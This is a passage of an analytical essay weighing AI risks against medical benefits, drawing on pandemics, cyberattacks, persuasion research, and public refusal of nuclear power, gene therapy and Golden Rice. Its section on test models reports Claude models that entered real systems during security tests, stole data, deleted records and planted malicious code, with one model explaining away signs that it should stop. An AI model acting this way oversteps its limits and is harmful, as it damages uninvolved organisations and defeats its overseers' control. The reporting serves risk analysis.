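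COVID-19 was large enough to count as catastrophic harm, while the Synnovis attack and the CrowdStrike outage were far too small. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years. Some of them died of other diseases because the pandemic had interrupted their care.

The pause in British breast screening was one of many such interruptions. Maringe and colleagues (*The Lancet Oncology*, 2020) estimated that late diagnoses in England would cause between 3,291 and 3,621 extra deaths from four common cancers within five years. That was a projection from the first months of the pandemic, and nobody can count such deaths individually. The WHO reported that the number of people newly diagnosed with tuberculosis worldwide fell from 7.1 million in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2020. The number fell because clinics were finding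 fewer of the people who had the disease, not because it had become rarer.

Medical research slowed too. Medidata, which supplies software for clinical trials, reported that the average trial site enrolled 65 per cent fewer new patients in March 2020 than in March 2019. Hospitals were short of staff and beds, and patients were afraid to come in. Recruitment picked up again later in the year.

### Cyberattacks by AI

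AI's ability to break into computer networks grew quickly in 2026. In April, a model completed for the first time a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberate weaknesses. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that these two OpenAI models had taken control of the network without human help in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

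*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took longer and cost more.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions that helped the models. Protective software ran on the machines, but no person or AI system was responding to intrusions. A setup error also let the models reach protected parts of the network without breaking through the outer ones. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. But it also lacked the outdated equipment that many real organisations keep, which would probably have made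 the attack easier.

Active defenders can make a large difference. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a test in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA attacked a water utility and a government organisation to see how they would respond. The attackers got into both. The utility noticed quickly and shut them out, but the government organisation failed to act on its own security alerts. AISI's network had strong technical protections, but nobody to respond to an intrusion as the utility did.

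Stopping a country's essential services is also much harder than entering one network. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI said that its results supported this rating for both models. But to cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to disable many organisations' systems and keep them disabled while engineers tried to repair them. Even states find this difficult. In December 2025 an attack on Poland's energy grid, which Britain and EU countries blamed on Russian intelligence, could have cut off 500,000 people, but it failed.

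AI may matter more by making ordinary attacks easier to carry out. Digital Health News reported that two-factor authentication, a second check when someone logs in, could have prevented the attack on Synnovis. If basic failings are enough to let criminals in, the number of victims depends largely on how much time the criminals have, and AI agents can save them time. The NCSC has already seen signs of this. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September, though none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

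In its annual report, the NCSC also called a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure with AI-powered software "highly likely" by 2028 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). It still expected defenders, who can also use AI, to keep a structural advantage because they control the systems under attack, provided they invest in using it. Such an attack could be as limited as the one on Synnovis, so the forecast suggests that serious disruption is likely, but not that catastrophe is.

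### Test models that entered real systems

During security tests, Anthropic's models broke into organisations that nobody meant to attack. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three such incidents, which it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September it added a fourth and published a fuller analysis. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet.

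In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloading users' data and deleting records. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious code into a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the code, and the model used information from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic at first thought that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that Mythos 5 had tended to explain away evidence that would have required it to stop. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the incident and gave it clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased Anthropic research model stopped during its own incident once it realised that its targets were real,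 but it continued in most reruns.

These incidents fell well short of a loss of control. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The models also ran without the safeguards of the released versions. However, in a simulated repeat of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

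AISI's *Incident Report* describes AI agents that took sustained action against real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests. The institute discovered this on 28 July 2026 after noticing unusual data transfers. So an AI system can damage real organisations without anyone wanting it to. Whether such an accident could disable a hospital or a power grid would depend on which systems the agent reached and how soon somebody noticed.

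### Biological misuse

Of the disasters described above, only the pandemic disrupted care almost everywhere at once. If AI helped someone start another, premise 2 would hold for most medical benefits, at least for a time. Official and company assessments have both found that AI models contain a great deal of relevant biological knowledge, but their conclusions about how much it would help someone cause harm are much less certain.

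AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 advanced systems. It found that models had outperformed experts with doctorates on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge, including advising on why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong. Companies had already begun to take precautions. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons. OpenAI added similar protections to its ChatGPT agent two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

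Having the right answers does not guarantee that someone can do the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to working with viruses. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the other group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

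The trial is evidence against the idea that a chatbot could turn an untrained person into a capable virologist in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about late 2026, when models are far stronger, or about people who already have laboratory skills. So few people in either group finished that the trial could also have missed a real effect. Someone who wanted to cause a pandemic would still need materials, equipment and time to practise, and would have to avoid attention.

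Safeguards also make misuse harder. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and to refuse a wider range of their requests that could serve either good or harmful ends. No public assessment gives a reliable probability that AI will help to cause a pandemic. The reasons to take the danger seriously are the size of the possible harm and how quickly the models are improving.

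### When a delay becomes a permanent loss

One objection to premise 2 is that societies recover from disasters. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and England did not regain its earlier population until the seventeenth. But farming, trade and universities continued, and the survivors' wages rose. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that Hiroshima had returned to its pre-war path of population growth by about 1975. If people can rebuild after losses like these, most disasters would only postpone AI's benefits.

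Crises can bring benefits sooner. COVID-19 sped up the development of mRNA vaccines, and companies have since adapted the technology to treat cancer. In Britain, the RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and showed by June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. A trial of that size would normally have taken years.

But RECOVERY, like the vaccines, relied on institutions that kept working through the pandemic. It could move fast because Britain's national health service let hospitals enrol patients under one simple set of rules. A disaster that broke such institutions would create the same urgency but leave scientists less able to respond. Research also sped up mainly for one disease, while many trials of other treatments stopped recruiting.

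Some people can permanently lose a benefit that society as a whole only receives late. If a new drug would save 50,000 lives a year and a disaster delays it by three years, society still gets the drug, but about 150,000 people die who would have lived. Even short delays can matter, including when a hospital later recovers completely. In a 2020 review for the *BMJ*, Hanna and colleagues found that each four-week delay to cancer surgery was associated with a 6 to 8 per cent higher risk of death.

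For society as a whole, a delay is more likely to become permanent if nobody unaffected by the disaster can help. *An interorganizational task force for disasters affecting US blood supply* describes how ransomware disrupted OneBlood, a large blood supplier in the south-eastern United States, in July 2024. Twenty other blood centres sent about 3,700 units of red cells and 1,400 of platelets, and hospitals could keep treating patients. An attack on all of those centres in the same week would have left OneBlood without this help. Cheap AI agents make simultaneous attacks easier to attempt, so AI could do more damage by weakening this kind of help than by making any one attack more sophisticated.

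Quick repair can also depend on luck. When the WannaCry ransomware spread through many countries in May 2017, a researcher found a way to switch it off on the first day. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* called the early discovery "fortuitous" but still counted 13,500 cancelled outpatient appointments at infected English hospitals.

Knowledge can disappear when the people and institutions that use it do. Around 1200 BC the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell, and the script that their clerks had used for accounts was lost. People in Greece did not write again for about 400 years, and then they used a new script, the Greek alphabet. The contents of a modern library are much harder to lose, because copies exist all over the world. Practical skills and living material are more vulnerable. In 2012, Hurricane Sandy flooded a New York University research building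 and killed thousands of laboratory mice, including strains that scientists had spent years breeding. Some laboratories could start again because colleagues elsewhere had the same strains.

Repeated disasters are another danger, particularly to long projects. Suppose a drug trial needs four years without a serious interruption and has to start again after each one. If interruptions come at random at an average rate of λ per year, the expected time to finish a trial of *T* years is (e^(λ*T*) − 1)/λ, excluding time for repairs. With one interruption every twenty years on average, the four-year trial takes about four years and five months. With one every two years it takes nearly 13 years, and with one every year more than 50. At the highest rate, most of today's patients would never receive the drug, even though no single interruption destroys the benefit.

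Real trials can usually pause and resume, as many did in 2020, so they would lose less time than this. They cannot resume if the volunteers have died, the records are gone or the company has run out of money. People may also refuse to restart a technology they blame for the disaster, and after extinction nobody would be left to restart it.

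## Lost trust and public refusal of a technology

People can refuse a beneficial technology even when it is available to them. For example, a clinic may be open and have a drug in stock that the government pays for, but people don't want it. Sometimes they refuse because misleading information has given them false beliefs about a product that works. In other cases, a real accident has turned the public against a whole technology, including parts of it that had nothing to do with the accident. Better information would help with the first problem, and fewer accidents would help with the second.

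### Vaccine refusal

By the end of May 2021, nearly any American adult who wanted a COVID-19 vaccine could get one free. Vaccination would have saved about 232,000 of the unvaccinated adults who died over the next fifteen months, according to *Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States* (Jia, Hanage and colleagues, 2023).

The researchers used weekly death rates from 30 states and cities with 68 per cent of the population. For each age group and week, they subtracted the death rate among vaccinated people from the rate among unvaccinated people and multiplied the difference by the number of unvaccinated people. For example, if 30 in a million unvaccinated people in their sixties died in a week, compared with 5 in a million vaccinated people of the same age, they counted 25 preventable deaths for every million unvaccinated people in that age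 group. This gave a total of 158,000 preventable deaths, which they scaled up to the whole country.

The method accounts only for differences in age and vaccination. The two groups may also have differed in earlier infections, other illnesses and how careful they were, but the researchers had no data to correct for this. The estimate also leaves out infections that vaccinated people would not have passed on, which probably makes it too low. KFF, an American health policy organisation, reached a similar figure in *COVID-19 preventable mortality* of at least 234,000 deaths between June 2021 and March 2022, or 60 per cent of all adult COVID-19 deaths in those months.

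Neither estimate separates people who distrusted the vaccine from people who had a medical reason to avoid it or never got round to having it. But even if distrust explains only a third of the deaths, about 77,000 people died because they distrusted a free and effective vaccine that was available to them.

Some of the distrust came from what people read online, though outright lies seem to have played a small part. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes a study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. They showed survey participants 130 headlines about vaccines and measured how each changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of each of 13,206 links that circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, then multiplied that effect by the number of people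 who had seen the link.

CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that sceptical stories fact-checkers had not flagged lowered the intention to vaccinate by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user. Stories flagged as false lowered it by 0.05 points, a 46-fold difference. The flagged stories did more damage per view, but they got only 0.3 per cent of the views. The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. Its headline had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together.

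The researchers estimated that without the sceptical stories as many as 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated. This figure is rough because it infers vaccinations from survey answers. The finding about reach is more solid, and it bears on the common fear that AI will produce huge numbers of forged stories. These will do little harm if few people see them, while a true story with a misleading headline can do a great deal if it reaches many people.

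### How far AI can change beliefs

AI is now better than the most skilled people at changing minds in one-to-one conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and people argue for British policy positions in text chats lasting about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, were paid to research them and could win cash prizes. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

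The AI's advantage came from volume. It replied with about 294 words in under a second, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuasion also correlated more closely with the number of factual claims in a conversation than with the number of accurate ones, so a persuader gains by adding claims even if some are wrong, which is a bad sign for shared knowledge. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

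When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the same people, typically ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had disappeared.

These experiments also required people to have a conversation with a persuader, which they seldom do in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion, which is closer to what people fear. They gave 3,160 participants a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21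 points for the single open conversation.

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. That seems right for the typical user and topic. But the covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when its subject came up, and it would have more chances on health, since people ask about their health or their children's vaccinations far more often than about economic policy. A one-point shift could also decide a close election if a company moved all its users in the same direction.

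Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that every campaign and intelligence agency can use persuasive AI, so its effects should be visible outside experiments by now. He finds no evidence of them. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, similarly expects that the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, 2026). But a covert campaign that worked well would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than the eight-week experiment.

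Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do also helps. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers showed some participants a card before the chat that disclosed the chatbot's aim and exact instructions. The card made the chatbot at least 2 points less persuasive on each of the 60 policy issues tested, while a simple label had little effect.

AI can weaken false beliefs as well as spread them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had an AI argue against it. Belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points among people who chatted with the AI about something else. In a companion experiment, the researchers removed one feature of the conversation at a time. Only removing the facts and arguments made a clear difference, reducing the drop in belief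 from 10.9 points to 3.8.

The team first reported this effect in *Science* in 2024. The journal has since published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, about errors in that paper's data. Phelan reports that the researchers say the corrected results match the original ones. The 2026 experiments use new participants, so they don't rely on the faulty data, but the same three people ran them.

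The same technique can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. An AI with its safeguards removed raised their belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of the model, GPT-4o, had similar effects in both directions. However, instructing the model to use only accurate information cut the rise by about two-thirds, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. The effect of AI conversations on public knowledge therefore depends a good deal on how companies configure the models.

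For the asymmetry argument, a changed belief matters only if it leads someone to take up a benefit. The evidence on vaccines is discouraging. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 1,297 parents whose children had not had the HPV vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancers. Some parents talked to a chatbot for three minutes, some read official leaflets and some did neither. The chatbot made parents more willing to vaccinate, but the leaflets did at least as well. After 45 days, only the leaflets still affected parents' intentions, and neither had increased the number who reported getting their child vaccinated.

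These studies all measure whether AI can move people towards a particular view. In 2023, Harris worried instead that people would no longer have a shared picture of reality. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested something like this in 2020 by showing British participants a fake video of Barack Obama. The video deceived few of them, but it left many unsure what to believe, and those people trusted news on social media less. A loss of trust like this could make people ignore good medical advice even if nobody had persuaded them of anything false. Nobody has yet measured how much of this loss of trust AI has caused.

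### Harris's comparison with social media

Harris often presents social media as a warning that people ignored. He said on The Great Simplification that it was "like a little baby AI" that only chose which posts people saw and in what order. He thinks even that was enough to wreck democracies and produce the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime. In his TED talk, he called the result a "totally preventable societal catastrophe", caused by companies that earned more the longer people stayed on their sites.

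Researchers disagree about how large the harm was. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since about 2012. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a review in *Nature* that most of the evidence is correlational, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more.

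Some studies can separate cause from effect. Facebook opened to one American college after another from 2004, and Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used the staggered dates to compare students who had access with students who did not yet. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job does. In a 2018 experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Those who left became slightly happier and less divided on political issues, but knew less about the news. When researchers repeated the experiment on a larger scale before the 2020 election, political division hardly changed.

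Such an experiment takes one person off Facebook while friends, politicians and newspapers stay on it. It therefore cannot detect harms that work through society as a whole, such as politicians becoming more extreme because extreme posts spread further. Harris's claim is mainly about harms of that kind. The evidence indicates real but modest harm to individuals and does not settle the effect on democracy.

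Social media is at most a precedent for corrosive harm in the asymmetry argument. Companies developed the mRNA vaccines during the years when social media was supposedly wrecking society, but some people the vaccines could have saved refused them, partly because of headlines in their feeds. Chatbots also reach people differently, because they mostly answer questions people ask, while a feed shows a headline to 50 million people who did not ask for it. The comparison fits better where AI chooses or writes what appears in the feed.

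### Nuclear power

Public refusal after an accident happens faster than a gradual loss of trust, and the harm it does is often easier to see. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people would eventually die of the radiation. Italians voted against nuclear power in a November 1987 referendum, and the country closed its reactors. Reactor construction also slowed in much of the world.

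The economists Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang estimated that the slowdown in reactor construction led to the loss of about 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. They worked out how many reactors countries would have built without the accident, then calculated the years of life lost to pollution from the fossil fuels burned instead.

That figure looks too high. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power produced worldwide since 1971 had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution. If preventing each death saved ten years of life, the total is around 18 million years. For that figure to be right, the reactors that were never built would have had to save many times as many years of life as the ones that were. The two teams used different methods to link pollution to death, which probably explains much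 of the gap.

It is also hard to say how much of the slowdown was due to Chernobyl. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors in 1978, a year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and eight years before Chernobyl. They stopped because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. An estimate that assumes the growth of earlier decades would have continued can therefore count reactors that nobody would have paid for as losses from the accident.

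In 2010 the German government extended the lives of the country's nuclear reactors. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and within days Germany took its oldest reactors off the grid. It closed eight of its 17 reactors that year and the last three in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to predict how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. A 2019 version of their study estimated that the added air pollution killed about 1,100 more people a year. The published version estimates the cost to society at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from those deaths.

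This estimate does not require guessing what anyone would have built, because the reactors already existed. But researchers know only roughly how many deaths a given amount of soot causes, and the yearly death toll falls as wind and solar power replace coal. Even so, the German response very probably killed more people than radiation from Fukushima, to which the Japanese government has attributed one death. Fear also caused deaths in Japan, where more than 2,000 people from the Fukushima region, most of them old, died from the strain of evacuation and its aftermath.

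### Gene therapy

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had an inherited liver disease that he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, in which doctors injected him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, and he died four days later.

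Investigators found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and that the consent form left out the deaths of monkeys given similar treatments. The trial's leader, James Wilson, also had a stake in a company that stood to profit. The FDA stopped all of his institute's human trials in January 2000, and American regulators tightened oversight of the whole field. Investors and young scientists turned to other fields. The FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017.

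There is no good estimate of how many people died because of the delay, but one disease suggests the scale. Around 200 babies are born in the United States each year with the most severe form of spinal muscular atrophy. Without treatment, most die or need permanent help with breathing before age two. The FDA approved a gene therapy for it, Zolgensma, in 2019. If Gelsinger's death delayed that approval by a year, about 200 children were born too early to get it as newborns, although some could have had a different drug that came out in late 2016.

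Public reaction caused only part of the delay, because the early treatments were not good enough. In French and British trials that began around the same time, gene therapy cured children with a deadly immune disorder but gave several of them leukaemia. In the years after 1999, researchers turned towards safer viruses, and Wilson's own laboratory discovered the one that Zolgensma uses. If researchers had carried on at full speed with the old virus, more volunteers might have died and the field might have lost more time.

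### Golden Rice

Golden Rice shows that people can refuse a technology that has harmed no one. Scientists engineered it to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. According to the World Health Organization, vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within a year of going blind.

Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the first version of golden rice in 2000, when Europeans had already turned against genetically modified food. One reason was mad cow disease, which has nothing to do with genetic modification. British ministers had told people for years that beef was safe, then admitted in March 1996 that it had probably given some of them a fatal brain disease. Modified food reached British shops the same year, and officials whom many people no longer believed said that it was safe too. Between 1998 and 2004, the European Union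 approved no new modified crops for farming.

Campaigners opposed Golden Rice from the start, and in 2013 protesters tore up a test field in the Philippines. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it, but a court revoked the permit in April 2024.

Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice. They took earlier calculations of how much disease the rice would prevent in India and assumed that farmers could have started growing it in the early 2000s. But the 2000 version contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and scientists published a far richer one only in 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was breeding the crop for Asian farmers, reported that its leading variety yielded less than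 ordinary rice. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover have argued that such problems delayed the crop more than the protesters did. The estimate is best read as the healthy life lost from not having Golden Rice, for all reasons combined.

### Disasters that people forgave

People who accept Harris's argument can cite these cases as a reason to prevent accidents, because one badly run trial or reactor can set a field back many years. His critics can cite them as evidence that fear destroys benefits, since coal smoke in Germany killed people whom the reactors would not have killed. Harris is especially open to this criticism because he hopes that greater fear of AI will change the course of the race.

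People have kept using some technologies after terrible accidents. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused severe limb defects in more than 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. People kept taking medicines, but governments regulated their sale more strictly. In 1962 the United States began to require companies to prove that a drug works before selling it. The FDA even approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, and later for a bone marrow cancer, under rules that require pregnancy tests and contraception for women who could conceive.

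Strict rules also have drawbacks. The number of new drugs reaching American patients each year fell by more than half in the years after the 1962 drug law, and the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had done patients more harm than good. But some of the missing drugs probably would not have worked. When experts reviewed about 3,400 medicines sold under the old rules, they found roughly 1,000 of them ineffective.

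Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Regulators around the world grounded the model, and it stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. Yet airlines carried about 4.5 billion passengers in 2019, more than in any earlier year. People could keep flying because regulators had grounded only the suspect model.

Regulation alone does not explain why the public accepts flying and medicine. Nuclear power is among the most tightly regulated industries in the world, and the COVID-19 vaccines went through large trials, yet many people refused both. With flying and medicine, the person taking the risk can also feel the benefit. A sick patient wants the drug, and someone crossing an ocean has no good alternative to a plane. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from coal, so a voter can reject the reactor and notice no difference at home.

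When people have an alternative, fear can push them from a safe technology to a more dangerous one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the next year.

### Refusal of AI

AI has not had an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, but a driverless car was involved in a smaller one in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of the driverless car, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car stopped on top of her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open with officials about the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Regulators treated the accident as one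 company's failure, much as they had treated the 737 MAX crashes, and a rival, Waymo, kept its permits and opened in more cities.

Residents who oppose data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of open land, and less about accidents. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local protests, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. In February 2026 New York state legislators proposed a pause of at least three years on permits for new data centres. Residents would have the same complaints even if AI worked perfectly, which makes the conflict easier to settle than one over fear. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for its electricity that its data centres would not raise households' bills.

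A company that one county turns away can usually build its data center in another, so local protests have so far moved and delayed AI's growth more than they have prevented it. A statewide or national pause would be harder to avoid. It would also affect all uses of AI at once, because the same data centers run medical research and video generators.

Schools are closer to outright refusal. Education Week reported that in September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages. It is unclear how much their students will lose. A Stanford review that Education Week covered in November found only 52 studies, out of 1,686 papers, that could test cause and effect. In those studies, students generally learned more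 when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

A school ban is also easy to undo. New York blocked ChatGPT on school computers in January 2023 and reversed the decision four months later. Germany cannot reverse the closure of its nuclear reactors in the same way, because their owners have begun to take them apart.

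## Lost income and political power

People may never get a cure that exists if they cannot pay for it and cannot make a government pay for it. Some critics expect AI to put most people in that position. They argue that AI would take over people's work, which would end their wages, and that governments would have less reason to listen to workers they no longer needed. When Harris described the asymmetry on The Great Simplification, he added that the benefits would probably go to the few people who have power over AI.

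Lost income could keep people from benefiting from AI even without a disaster. Hospitals and power stations could all be working, but people would lack the means to pay. An earlier medical advance shows how much the ability to pay can matter.

### HIV drugs in Africa

In July 1996, researchers reported at a conference in Vancouver that a combination of three drugs could suppress HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. Patients who keep taking the drugs can live for decades, though the drugs do not cure the infection. In the United States, the death rate from AIDS fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997. But in sub-Saharan Africa, where most people with HIV lived, hardly anyone got the drugs. The World Health Organization estimated that about 100,000 people there were taking them at the end of 2003, out of more than 4 million who needed them urgently.

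The main obstacle was price. In 2000 the three drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient per year, while the poorest countries spent a little over $10 per person per year on all health care. Treating 4 million people would have cost over $40 billion a year. Patents kept cheaper copies out of many countries, and about 40 drug companies sued South Africa over a 1997 law that made it easier to import cheaper medicines.

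Officials also doubted that HIV treatment would work in Africa. In 2001 Andrew Natsios, the head of the American aid agency, argued that many Africans could not take pills on schedule because they had never seen a clock or a watch. Edward Mills and colleagues later reviewed the evidence and found that patients in Africa took their pills more reliably than patients in North America. In South Africa, President Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government did not approve a public treatment programme until late 2003.

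In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered the three drugs to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient a year, about 97 per cent below the earlier price. Cipla could copy them because India did not yet grant patents on medicines themselves. At the new price, treating 4 million people would cost $1.4 billion a year. The companies dropped their lawsuit that April after protests in several countries. Donors set up the Global Fund in 2002, and the United States announced a $15 billion programme, PEPFAR, in 2003. By the end of 2010, about 5 million people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking the drugs.

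Based on United Nations estimates, very roughly 8 million people in the region died of AIDS from 1997 to 2003. The drugs could not have saved all of them, since many places had no clinic to test or treat patients. If treatment had reached only one in four, about 2 million people would have lived longer. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues made a more careful estimate for South Africa alone. They compared the number of people the government treated between 2000 and 2005 with the number it could feasibly have treated, and concluded that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

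This case supports only part of the critics' fear, because HIV drugs did not make anyone poor. It does show that a proven treatment can fail to reach millions of people who can't afford it. They eventually got it through a rival manufacturer and campaigners who could put pressure on governments and companies. Many patients still depend on decisions made in other countries. When the United States froze most of its foreign aid in January 2025, some HIV clinics in Africa closed.

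### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse." One explanation is that a government funded by oil has little need for productive citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect in five steps.

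1. Governments and companies invest in people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power, for example by voting or rebelling.
2. AI becomes able to do most work better and more cheaply than people. Companies first stop hiring junior staff, then replace employees higher up.
3. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies and the businesses that use AI, and much less on taxes from workers.
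4. Schools, public services and welfare no longer bring in a return, so governments cut them.
5. People without wages or public support have no bargaining power with which to demand a share of AI's benefits.

Drago and Laine suggest watching government revenue for signs of step 3. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

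The argument depends most on step 4, because a government with no financial reason to help people may still help them. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that shows how widely oil states differ. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt.

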